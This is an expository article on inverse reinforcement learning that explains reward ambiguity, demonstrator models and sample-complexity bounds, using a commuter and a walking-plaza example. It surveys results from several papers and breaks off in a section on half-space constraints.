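# Inverse reinforcement learning with few demonstrations and many possible actions

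## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and from what

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the part of machine learning that tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or another machine. IRL represents what the agent wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and infers this function from demonstrations, which are recordings of the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

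Kalman posed a version of the problem in 1964, well before machine learning researchers took it up, when he asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a cost function from the controls that minimise it. Economists worked on similar questions in the 1970s (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). The usual starting point today is Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which posed the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Engineers have since used IRL to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flights and to predict the routes of taxis (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

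### A decision problem with the reward missing

A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential choice, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. For a commuter driving to work, the state s is the car's location and anything else that matters for the trip, such as the time and the traffic. The action a is the driver's choice at each junction to go left, right or straight on. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state; for example, the slip road to the motorway usually leads to moving traffic but sometimes to a jam. The reward r(s, a) covers everything the driver likes or dislikes about that stretch of road, including the travel time, the toll and the view. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward that comes one step later count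 for γ times as much. S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.

A policy π(a|s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. V(s) is the total discounted reward that a driver following the policy can expect from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the same total if the driver first takes action a:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states the action may lead to. A dull side street that leads to a fast road has a low r and a high Q. Drivers who plan ahead choose based on Q, so an observer trying to infer r has to separate the immediate reward from later rewards. Cao and colleagues regard this as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

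In Arora and Doshi's definition, inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding the reward that best explains either a demonstrator's policy or a set of recorded trajectories, given the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. The demonstrator is whoever produces the recordings (many papers say "expert"). One demonstration is one trajectory, such as a single morning's drive. Twenty mornings with fifteen junctions each give n = 20 demonstrations and N = 300 state-action pairs, one per junction.

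Ng and Russell treated two versions of the problem. In the easier version, the observer knows the entire policy, including what the driver would do at junctions the driver has never reached. In the other, which they considered more realistic, the observer has only a finite set of trajectories, and the number of demonstrations matters only in this version.

### Why not simply copy?

A learner could imitate the commuter directly, without inferring a reward. Behavioural cloning does this by fitting a policy with supervised learning, using each recorded state as an input and the action taken there as the correct output. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the contrast with inverse reinforcement learning as one between how an expert solves a task and why the expert behaves that way.

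If a bridge on the route closes, the cloned policy still turns left at the lights, toward the barrier, but someone who knows how the commuter weighs time against tolls can plan a new route. Arora and Doshi argue that even a small change in the transition probabilities will probably make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still applies. Ng and Russell went further and called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans*, The Gradient, 2018).

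Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that whether the inferred reward has to be the true one depends on its use. A builder who only wants a machine that performs well can accept a wrong reward if it produces good behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm ends with a policy nearly as good as the expert's, judged by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. They had in mind tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down how the different aims trade off. Good performance is not enough for a person who wants to know what the commuter actually prefers, or what the commuter will do in another town.

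### Two models of the demonstrator

An observer cannot infer what someone wants from their actions alone. A commuter who sits in a traffic jam every day might enjoy jams, or might hate them and plan badly. The observer therefore has to assume a rule for how rewards lead to behaviour, and most IRL algorithms assume either that the demonstrator is always optimal or that the demonstrator is soft-optimal.

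An always-optimal demonstrator takes an action with the highest Q in every state. For this case Ng and Russell found an exact test. Suppose that rewards belong to states, and label the demonstrated action in each state a₁. Let R be the list of the S rewards and P_a the table of transition probabilities under action a. The demonstrated policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every entry.

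The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the list of long-run values V for someone who drives as the demonstrator does. Multiplying it by P_a₁ gives the expected value after the demonstrated action, and multiplying it by P_a gives the expected value after the alternative. The test therefore consists of S(A − 1) inequalities, each requiring that one alternative in one state have no higher expected value than the demonstrated action. The rewards that pass make up the feasible reward set. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. To choose among the rewards that pass, they used heuristics that favor a wide gap between the best action and the next best, and small rewards over large ones.

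There is a further drawback. A driver who never takes the second-best road gives an observer no idea how close a second it was, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes of deterministic demonstrators in general. A soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/β)

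The sum in the denominator runs over all A actions. It is the normaliser, which turns the exponentiated values into probabilities. The temperature β sets how random the demonstrator is. Suppose that two routes have long-run values of −20 and −25, in minutes. With β = 1 the driver takes the better route more than 99% of the time, with β = 5 about 73% of the time, and with β = 50 barely more than half the time. (Some authors, Skalse and Abate among them, write β for the reciprocal of the temperature in this formula, so that a large β in their work means a careful driver.)

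The Q in the formula may be the ordinary one, which assumes perfect choices from the next step on, or a "soft" one, which allows for randomness in later choices too and adds a bonus for it. Skalse and Abate motivate the soft version with the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes, which is slightly faster unless the traveller misses a connection. An ideal planner might choose the route with changes, but a person with limited planning ability may well prefer the direct train.

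Neither model describes people exactly. The soft-optimal one has a large practical advantage, though, which appears on taking logarithms:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = β log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) )

How often the driver takes the worse road measures how much worse it is. The demonstrator's lapses become data.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

The frequencies still determine only differences in Q, and r is only a part of Q. Consider a driver with β = 1 and γ = 0.9 who faces a single junction. The ring road leads to the station car park and the high street leads to the office car park, and the trip ends when the car is parked. An observer has watched long enough to be certain that the driver takes the ring road three times in four. The Q-value of the ring road must then exceed that of the high street by log 3, or about 1.10. All three of these rewards produce that difference.

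| | Taking the ring road | Taking the high street | Parking at the station | Parking at the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Reward 3 | 10.10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

Under Reward 1, the driver likes the ring road. Under Reward 2, the driver is indifferent between the roads but likes the station car park, whose reward of 1.22 is worth 1.10 after multiplying by the discount factor of 0.9. Under Reward 3, the driver loves the ring road but hates the car park at the end of it, and the total is 10.10 − 9, which is again 1.10. As long as the town stays the same, observing the driver's morning trips will never provide evidence for one of these rewards over another.

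Then the council reroutes the ring road so that it ends at the office car park. A driver with Reward 1 still takes the ring road three times in four. A driver with Reward 2 is equally likely to take the ring road or the high street, and one with Reward 3 now almost always takes the ring road.

This is reward ambiguity, and for the soft model Cao and colleagues worked out its full extent. With soft values, V(s) equals β times the logarithm of the normaliser, so that β log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives r(s, a) = V(s) + β log π(a|s) − γ E[V(s′)]. The observer can estimate π and the transition probabilities, but has no evidence about V. And none is to be had: Cao and colleagues proved that one can put any function f of the state in its place. The rewards compatible with the policy are exactly

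r(s, a) = f(s) + β log π(a|s) − γ E[f(s′)], for any function f,

and each f turns out to be the long-run value function that goes with its reward. The three rewards in the table differ only in the value of f at the station car park, which is 0, then 1.22, then −10. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same formula for continuous states, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous actions, which would cover something like the angle of a steering wheel. Using ordinary Q-values would not help either. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that two rewards which the soft version cannot tell apart are also indistinguishable under the ordinary one, and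 vice versa.

Cao and colleagues counted how much of the reward a policy leaves undetermined. With S states and A actions, a reward table has S × A entries. A policy supplies only S(A − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves S degrees of freedom in the reward, one per state, regardless of the number of actions. The undetermined share of the table is therefore 1/A, which is half with two actions per state and one hundredth with a hundred.

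This ambiguity weakens the argument from transfer. Ng and Russell's praise of the reward applies to the true reward, but the learner has only one of a family of rewards that fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate conclude that the ambiguity does no harm while the learner uses the reward in the environment it came from, but that nobody can guarantee good results in a different one. In the commuter's town, for example, Reward 3 contains a 9 that offset the old car park, and after the rerouting it offsets nothing. The problem is worse if the reward may also depend on the state that actually follows an action. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any choice of values, some reward fits the original behaviour perfectly and takes those values in the new environment wherever the two environments' transition probabilities differ.

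A second environment can pose a risk, but observing the driver there can also help identify the reward. The three rewards predict different frequencies after the rerouting, so if the observer also records the driver then, at most one of them will fit the data. More generally, Cao and colleagues showed that the policies of soft-optimal demonstrators with the same reward typically determine that reward up to an added constant if the demonstrators act in two sufficiently different environments or have two different discount factors.

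### What more demonstrations can do

The observer in the example had watched for years, and watching longer would not have helped. In practice, observers have usually watched far too little, which causes sampling error, a different kind of error that more data does reduce. Observers can't see π directly, so they have to estimate it from the demonstrator's actions. The simplest estimate of π(a|s) is the number of times the demonstrator took a in s, divided by the number of visits to s. It converges on the true probability as the number of visits grows.

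Convergence can be slow. For the driver at the junction, the true difference in Q is 1.10, and the standard error of its estimate is about 0.23 after 100 mornings and 0.023 after 10,000. The driver takes the high street on average one morning in four, so there is a 32% chance that they don't take it at all in the first four mornings. The estimated probability of taking it is then zero, so its logarithm and the inferred reward are both minus infinity.

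Belomestny and colleagues' method handles sampling error and ambiguity separately. They first estimate the policy from the demonstrations, which amounts to behavioural cloning, and then use least squares to pick one standard member of the family of compatible rewards. More demonstrations bring the reward estimate closer to that member. They acknowledge that the procedure does not determine whether that member is the demonstrator's own reward.

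The learner also has to estimate the transition probabilities, but it can often do this without the demonstrator, by gathering environment samples, which are observations of what follows an action. Any test driver or a traffic simulator can supply these. Demonstrations have to come from the person whose preferences are in question, and they accumulate only as fast as that person acts. The 10,000 mornings above would take about forty years of commuting. When the task takes skill, as with the helicopter, only a few people can demonstrate it at all. Arora and Doshi also observe that larger problems need more trajectories to cover them equally well.

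How many demonstrations does a learner need to infer a reward to a given accuracy, and how does that number change as the action set grows? It is not obvious whether more actions should raise or lower it. With S states and A actions, the learner has S(A − 1) probabilities to estimate, so more actions mean more to estimate from the same few recorded choices. But each choice also rules out more alternatives. If a driver who is always optimal picks one road out of a hundred, the reward must make that road at least as good as each of the other ninety-nine, which gives ninety-nine inequalities that the reward must satisfy.

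## How many demonstrations are needed depends on what is to be learned

People may record the commuter's drives for different purposes. A transport researcher might want every reward that fits the driver's habits, to see how much those habits leave undetermined. A city planner might need only one reward that fits, to predict the effect of a new road. The maker of a self-driving car may want only a policy that does as well as the commuter by the commuter's own standards, and have no use for a reward. Even for the same town and driver, the known bounds on how much data these tasks require differ by orders of magnitude.

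Each bound is on the sample complexity, the number of samples a learner needs to come within a chosen accuracy ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. An upper bound is a number of samples with which some algorithm meets this requirement on every problem. A lower bound is a number below which every algorithm fails to meet it on at least one problem. O(x) means at most a constant times x, and Ω(x) means at least a constant times x. Both bounds describe the hardest problems, so an actual town may be much easier.

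Papers use the word "sample" to mean three different things. In some it means a demonstration, which is a whole trip by the commuter. In others it means the commuter's answer to a single question, such as "what would you do at this junction at 8:15?", which I'll call a demonstrator query. It can also mean an environment sample, which a test driver can collect without the commuter. A large action set can multiply the number of samples needed of one kind without changing the number needed of another.

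### The whole feasible set

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took on the most demanding target, the whole feasible reward set of an always-optimal demonstrator. Trips in their model have a fixed length of H decisions, called the horizon, and there is no discounting. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and rewards, transitions and policy may all change from one step h to the next. A reward is then feasible exactly when one can write it as

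r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − G_h(s, a) · 1{π_h(a|s) = 0}

Here V is a function of state and step that equals zero once the trip is over, and G is a function that is never negative. The last factor is 1 if the demonstrator never takes action a in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. If the demonstrator sometimes takes a, it must be among the best actions, so its reward plus the value of what follows must equal V. If the demonstrator never takes a, that sum may fall short of V by any amount G, including zero.

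The formula resembles the one for soft-optimal demonstrators, with V in place of the arbitrary function f. In that case the learner could estimate β log π(a|s) from the driver's choices, but here the size of G remains undetermined.

Since the policy appears only inside the last factor, how often the demonstrator takes an action does not matter. An optimal driver who takes the ring road 99 mornings in 100 and the high street on the other one must find the two equally good, and so must a driver who alternates between them. All the learner has to do is sort the actions in each state into those the driver sometimes takes and those the driver never takes. (For a soft-optimal driver, whose frequencies do matter, the number of observed choices can have a lower bound proportional to A.)

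Sorting the actions takes few observations. If the demonstrator has one fixed action in each state at each step, Metelli and colleagues point out that one query for each combination is enough, which makes HS queries however many actions there are. If the demonstrator mixes several equally good actions, the risk is that the learner misses one. An action with probability p goes unseen in k observations with probability (1 − p)^k. A road that the driver takes 5% of the time therefore needs 90 observations at that junction before the chance of missing it falls below 1%. The general lower bound, when every action the demonstrator uses has at least probability π_min, is

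SH log(1/δ) / (8 log(1/(1 − π_min)))

This bound contains neither A nor ε. The accuracy ε drops out because missing an action causes a large error. In the example used in the proof, it shifts the feasible set by at least 1, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1. As π_min approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity and the problem becomes unlearnable. A large action set can still raise the bound by lowering π_min, since a demonstrator who spreads their choices over fifty equally good actions takes at least one of them no more than 2% of the time. This effect depends on the number of actions the demonstrator uses, which may be far smaller than A.

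The other unknown in the formula is E[V_{h+1}(s′)], the expected value of wherever the action leads. The learner needs it for every action, including the ones the demonstrator never takes, because an untaken road restricts the reward only by way of where it would have led. This is how A comes in. The main result of Metelli and colleagues is that any algorithm for recovering the feasible set needs, on some problem, at least

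Ω( H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S) )

samples. They prove this for a learner who already knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly, so the bound counts environment samples and no demonstrations at all.

In a small example from the proof, the demonstrator always takes the same road at one junction. Every road leads to one of two places with equal probability, except for one alternative, which leads to the first place slightly more often. If the first place is worth more, that alternative is the better choice unless the demonstrator's road has a higher immediate reward that makes up for the difference. The learner therefore cannot determine which rewards fit the demonstrator's choice until it finds that alternative, and to do so it must try every alternative often enough to detect a small difference in probability. More demonstrations don't help, because the demonstrator never takes any of the alternatives.

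The other factors have a similar explanation. There are H × S × A combinations of step, state and action, and in the worst case a sample from one gives no information about the others. Estimating a distribution over S possible next states with a total error of η takes about S/η² samples. An error early in the trip can affect all the remaining steps, up to H of them, so η must be about ε/H, and each combination needs about SH²/ε² samples. Multiplying by the HSA combinations gives H³S²A/ε², which is the larger part of the bound unless δ is extremely small. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples across steps, and H³ becomes H².

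Suppose the town has 100 locations and 4 actions, and that a trip takes 15 decisions. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and the constants in the theorem, the learner needs at least 2.9 million environment samples. If the driver has fixed habits, 1,500 demonstrator queries are enough to determine the policy. With 40 actions instead of 4, the learner needs at least 29 million environment samples but still only 1,500 demonstrator queries. Metelli and colleagues show that sampling every combination equally often matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so a cleverer way of exploring would not help much in the worst case.

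Whether the factor A appears also depends on where the learner must be accurate. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a learner who has only complete trajectories from the demonstrator and must estimate both the policy and the transitions from them. They measured the error in state values only along the demonstrator's own routes. For small ε, H³S log 𝒩/ε² demonstrations then suffice, up to logarithmic factors. Here log 𝒩 measures how varied the candidate functions V are, and it is at most of order S. The number of actions appears only in a smaller term that grows as 1/ε. When Zhao and colleagues instead required accuracy under every possible policy, and let the learner explore, their bound became H⁴SA log 𝒩/ε². The extra factor A comes from having to learn about roads the demonstrator does not use, which is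 necessary only if someone will later drive on them.

Zhao and colleagues also considered a demonstrator who answers yes or no when asked whether they would ever take a given action. With these answers, the learner does not have to wait for rare actions to turn up, and the bound no longer depends on π_min.

### Testing a given reward

All of these bounds grow with the number of states S, which makes them impractical for a driver whose state includes the traffic. A common remedy is to assume structure, such as a linear Markov decision process, in which each state-action pair has d known features and both the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them. What the learner finds out in one state then carries over to others. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) showed in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that learning the feasible set still requires Ω(S) demonstrator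 queries under this assumption, even if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state and the learner can query any state.

This time the learner does lack demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues also proved that, if the learner already knows the policy, it can recover the feasible set with about H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ)) episodes of exploration, a number that does not depend on S. The difficulty is that a reward is either in the feasible set or outside it, and one unobserved choice in one remote state can decide which.

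Their remedy is to grade rewards instead. They illustrate it with a person who may eat a muffin, a cake or a bad vegetable soup, and whose true rewards for these are 1, 0.99 and −1. The person always eats the muffin. Now consider two wrong guesses:

| | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Loss from eating the muffin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Guess 1 | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
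| Guess 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Guess 1 is nearly right and guess 2 is absurd, but the feasible set excludes both because the muffin isn't the best choice under either. The last column shows what Lazzati and colleagues call a reward's (non)compatibility with the demonstrator. It is the expected total reward of the best policy minus that of the demonstrator's policy, both computed with the reward being tested. The feasible set contains exactly the rewards for which this difference is zero. A learner who accepts every reward with a difference below some threshold gets a somewhat larger set, and no longer has to get every state right.

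The CATY-IRL algorithm takes one candidate reward at a time and estimates how far the demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best achievable total. It estimates the demonstrator's total from the demonstrations and the best achievable total by exploring the environment. If the reward is linear in d features, about H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations suffice, whatever the number of states or actions. The demonstrator's total is an average over trips, so a place the driver rarely visits has little effect on it, whereas such a place counted in full for the feasible set.

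Exploration requires more episodes. Without linear transitions, CATY-IRL needs about H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)) episodes if it must be able to test any reward, or H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² if there are only a few candidates. Lazzati and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. In a fully linear environment, H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ)) episodes suffice. If neither rewards nor transitions have any structure, their bound for demonstrations, H³SA log(1/δ)/ε², also includes a factor of A, but they note that other known results would remove it for a deterministic demonstrator.

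A third guess, which gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1, shows the drawback of this leniency. The loss from eating the muffin is again 0.01, as for guess 1, although this guess has the person enjoying the soup and hating the cake. Demonstrations of muffin eating contain no evidence about the ranking of the other two. This may not matter much with three options, but with a thousand, a reward can pass the test while being wrong about nearly all of the options the demonstrator did not choose.

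### Finding one adequate reward

A learner that may return any feasible reward needs no data, because a reward of zero everywhere fits every demonstrator. The problem becomes nontrivial only when the reward must strictly favour the demonstrated actions. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) studies this version, with discounting and rewards that depend only on the state.

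Komanduru and Honorio started from Ng and Russell's S(A − 1) inequalities and treated the coefficients of each one as a point in S-dimensional space. A reward that isn't zero everywhere corresponds to a plane through the origin, and it satisfies the inequalities when all the points lie on one side of the plane or on it. In some problems no such plane exists, and only the zero reward fits. In others, every such plane touches at least one point, so at least one alternative always ties with the demonstrated action. In the rest, some plane has all the points strictly on one side, and the demonstrated policy can be strictly optimal. Komanduru and Honorio call the clearance between the plane and the points β, but I use β for the temperature, so I'll call the clearance the margin.

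The margin matters because the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, and errors in those estimates move the points. Suppose one road leads to a quiet street 51% of the time and another does so 50% of the time, and the driver always takes the first. If the driver cares only about which kind of street they reach, they must like quiet streets at least as much as the other kind. But if the learner estimates 49% for the first road, it will conclude that the driver likes the other kind at least as much as quiet streets. When the alternatives are exactly tied, no finite number of samples can rule out this kind of error.

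With a positive margin, Komanduru and Honorio look for the smallest reward, measured by the sum of its absolute values, that satisfies all the estimated inequalities with room to spare. They proved that this reward also satisfies the true inequalities as long as the estimated points are off by at most half the margin. For that, a number of samples of order

S² log(SA) / margin²

is enough. A sample here is an observed transition, and the learner knows the demonstrator's policy from the outset. In their simulations the actions that generated the data were random, so no demonstrator took part. The bound is nonetheless steep. In one of the simulated problems, with five states, five actions and a margin of about 0.0032, the expression comes to nearly 8 million before constants. Around the predicted number their method succeeded in almost all of thirty random problems, while the linear programme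 of Ng and Russell, given the same data, did much worse.

The logarithm of A here and the factor A in the bound for the feasible set differ mostly because the samples are counted differently. The proof uses the stated number of samples to estimate the transition table for each action, and there are A such tables. The total number of observations therefore still grows roughly in proportion to A, and the logarithm only accounts for the higher risk that at least one of many tables is very inaccurate.

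Komanduru and Honorio proved the matching lower bound in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They built a family of S problems that have almost the same transition probabilities but require different rewards. Telling them apart takes on the order of log S information, and each observed transition supplies only about 1/S, so the learner needs on the order of S log S transitions. The proof bounds the length of a single trajectory, which again serves to estimate transitions, although Metelli and colleagues describe the result as a bound on the number of trajectories. All the problems in the family have two actions, so the result has no bearing on large action sets. Neither bound measures how long one has to watch the demonstrator.

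A reward that satisfies all the inequalities may still be the wrong one for the city planner with the new road. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing ways of choosing among feasible rewards by how they handle this risk. Some methods use whichever feasible reward the algorithm happens to find. Others plan for the worst feasible reward, which can produce very cautious policies, and others average over the feasible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that the popular choice to weight all rewards between −1 and 1 equally when averaging makes some policies more probable than others before any demonstrations are seen. They propose weights without this bias and derive a formula for the resulting average reward, which the learner can estimate from demonstrations alone.

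### Matching the demonstrator's performance

The maker of the self-driving car has the easiest target. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as minutes in traffic, tolls and sharp turns, with unknown weights. The value of a policy is then the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature over a trip. Two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good whatever the weights are, so the learner can look for a policy that matches the demonstrator's d feature expectations without learning the weights.

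The number of demonstrations this takes follows from a standard inequality for averages, due to Hoeffding. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, its discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The probability that the average over n trips misses the true expectation by more than τ is then at most 2 exp(−2nτ²(1 − γ)²). Abbeel and Ng needed the errors in all d features, combined as a Euclidean distance, to stay below ε/2. Each one must then stay below ε/(2√d), and solving for n gives

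n ≥ 2d log(2d/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated the problem as a game between a learner who picks a policy and an opponent who picks the weights. Their weights add up to one, so the error in the value can't exceed the largest error in any single feature. The error allowed in each feature therefore doesn't shrink as the number of features d grows, which removes the factor d in front of the logarithm. For ten features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and an ε of one tenth of the largest possible value, the formula above gives about 12,000 trips, and removing the factor d reduces this to about 1,200.

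Neither number depends on S or A. Learning from a driver with a thousand roads to choose from at every junction takes no more demonstrations than learning from one with two, provided that the same ten features cover everything the driver cares about. The learner must still know where the roads lead to find a policy with the right feature averages. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) note in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* that the early analyses assumed the learner either knew the transition probabilities or had data that covered the environment well.

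Behavioural cloning is the natural baseline because it needs no environment samples. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed a learner that picks the best-fitting policy from a finite class Π. Li and colleagues summarise the result with rewards scaled so that a whole trip earns at most 1. In their summary, the learner needs about log|Π|/ε demonstrations if the demonstrator is deterministic and about σ² log|Π|/ε² if the demonstrator is stochastic, where σ² is the variance of the demonstrator's total reward.

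The gap between 1/ε and 1/ε² comes from whether the demonstrator is deterministic or random. When the demonstrator is deterministic, one visit to a junction is enough to learn what they do there, so the learner makes mistakes only at junctions that no recorded trip has reached. The chance of reaching such a junction falls in proportion to 1/n. When the demonstrator is random, the learner has to estimate averages, whose errors fall only as 1/√n.

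The number of actions affects the requirement through the size of Π. If each of S states can have any of A actions, there are A^S deterministic policies, and log|Π| is S log A. For the town with 100 locations, this is 139 with 4 actions and 369 with 40. Having ten times as many actions raises the requirement less than threefold, whereas the environment samples for the feasible set went up tenfold. Even this increase may be an artefact of the analysis. For deterministic demonstrators in an environment without special structure, Li and colleagues cite a bound of order HS/ε by Rajaraman and colleagues (2020). This bound doesn't depend on A, because seeing the driver turn left once at a location rules out all the other turns there.

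Inferring a reward can reduce the number of demonstrations further, but it requires samples from the environment. In each round of adversarial imitation learning, the algorithm looks for a reward under which the demonstrator does much better than the learner's current policy, then finds a policy that does well under that reward. If no reward in the class ℛ separates the learner from the demonstrator, the learner has matched the demonstrator. Li and colleagues analyse a version called MB-AIL, which also builds a model of the environment from the learner's own trajectories. It needs about σ² log|ℛ|/ε² demonstrations, compared with σ² log|Π|/ε² for cloning.

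Learning a reward takes fewer demonstrations than learning a policy when the possible rewards are simpler than the possible policies. For example, a driver's route through a town can be intricate even though it follows from a few preferences about time and tolls. The class of rewards is then far smaller than the class of policies, so the learner needs fewer demonstrations to identify the reward. The route is intricate because of the town's layout, which the learner can explore without the driver. If the rewards are as varied as the policies, exploration saves no demonstrations.

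Exploration can reduce the number of demonstrations by at most the logarithmic factor for the size of the class. Li and colleagues proved that a learner with access to the environment still needs on the order of σ²/ε² demonstrations, the same lower bound as for cloning, so halving ε still takes four times as many. They also give what they describe as a lower bound on exploration, but it shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows, so it constrains the learner only when there are very few.

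### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants and, in most rows, logarithmic factors. The values of ε are not directly comparable because the papers measure errors on different scales. ε is the error in single rewards for Metelli and colleagues, in the values of states for Zhao and colleagues, and in the total reward of a trip in the rows on compatibility and on policies. "Needs" marks a lower bound and "enough" an upper bound.

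| Target | Bound | What the bound counts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feasible set, policy already known (Metelli and colleagues) | Needs H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S) | Environment samples |
| Whole feasible set, transitions already known, deterministic demonstrator (Metelli and colleagues) | HS is enough | Demonstrator queries |
| Whole feasible set, linear environment (Lazzati and colleagues) | Needs S | Demonstrator queries |
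| Feasible set, accurate only along the demonstrator's routes (Zhao and colleagues) | H³S log 𝒩/ε² is enough | Demonstrations, which also supply the transitions |
| Compatibility of a given reward, linear in d features (Lazzati and colleagues) | H³d log(1/δ)/ε² is enough | Demonstrations |
| Compatibility of any reward, no structure (Lazzati and colleagues) | Needs H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)), which is also enough | Exploration episodes |
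| One strictly fitting reward (Komanduru and Honorio) | S² log(SA)/margin² is enough | Environment samples for each action |
| One strictly fitting reward, two actions (Komanduru and Honorio) | Needs S log S | Environment samples |
| Policy as good as the demonstrator's, d features (Abbeel and Ng) | d log(d/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)²) is enough | Demonstrations |
| The same (Syed and Schapire) | log(d/δ)/(ε²(1 − γ)²) is enough | Demonstrations |
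| Policy by cloning, deterministic demonstrator (Foster, Block and Misra) | log(number of policies)/ε is enough | Demonstrations |
| Policy by cloning, random demonstrator (Foster, Block and Misra) | σ² log(number of policies)/ε² is enough | Demonstrations |
| Policy by adversarial imitation (Li and colleagues) | σ² log(number of rewards)/ε² is enough | Demonstrations, with exploration counted separately |

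## What a larger action set does to the inference

The number of actions A multiplies the amount of data a learner needs in some of the bounds above and does not appear in others. Leaving aside exploration of the environment, the difference mostly depends on whether the reward relates the actions to each other, so that seeing someone take one action is evidence about the value of the others.

### One choice and two kinds of reward

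A walker stands in a round plaza from which A streets lead off at equal angles. The walker wants to get as far as possible in one compass direction, which an observer does not know. The value of a street is the cosine of the angle between it and the preferred direction, so a walker who always chooses optimally takes the street closest to that direction. From this choice, the observer can narrow the preferred direction to a range of 360/A degrees, which is 90 degrees with four streets and 3.6 degrees with 100.

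Now suppose that each street has its own unrelated value, because one has a good bakery, another has a friend's house, and so on. One choice among 100 reveals which street is best, but the other 99 can still come in any of 99! orders, a number with 156 digits.

The choice carries the same amount of information in both cases. If each street is equally likely beforehand to be the favourite, the choice provides log₂ A bits, which is 2 bits for four streets and about 6.6 bits for 100. The cases differ in how much there is to learn. A full ranking of 100 unrelated values takes log₂(100!), or about 525 bits, to specify. For the walker with a preferred direction, only 200 rankings of the 100 streets are possible, and one choice leaves two of them. The second-best street is either the left or the right neighbour of the chosen one, and that determines the rest of the order.

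Inferring the weights of more features takes more information. If the walker weighs ten features of a street and only the proportions between the weights matter, there are nine quantities to find. Halving the uncertainty about each takes 9 bits, which requires at least two choices among 100 options or five choices among four options.

Randomness in the walker's choices limits how much a larger set of streets helps the observer. If the ideal street is worth 1 and the opposite one −1, a soft-optimal walker with β = 0.1 typically picks a street about 19 degrees from the preferred direction, whether there are 100 streets or 1,000. Going from four streets to twenty helps the observer a great deal, but after that only seeing the walker make more choices helps. After 100 observed choices, the standard error falls to about 1.9 degrees.

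### Half-spaces

The plaza is a special case of the linear rewards that Abbeel and Ng assumed. Let w be the unknown weights of the d features, and let μ(s, a) be the feature expectations if the demonstrator takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. Then Q(s, a) = w·μ(s, a), and if an always-optimal demonstrator takes a in s,

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every b ≠ a.

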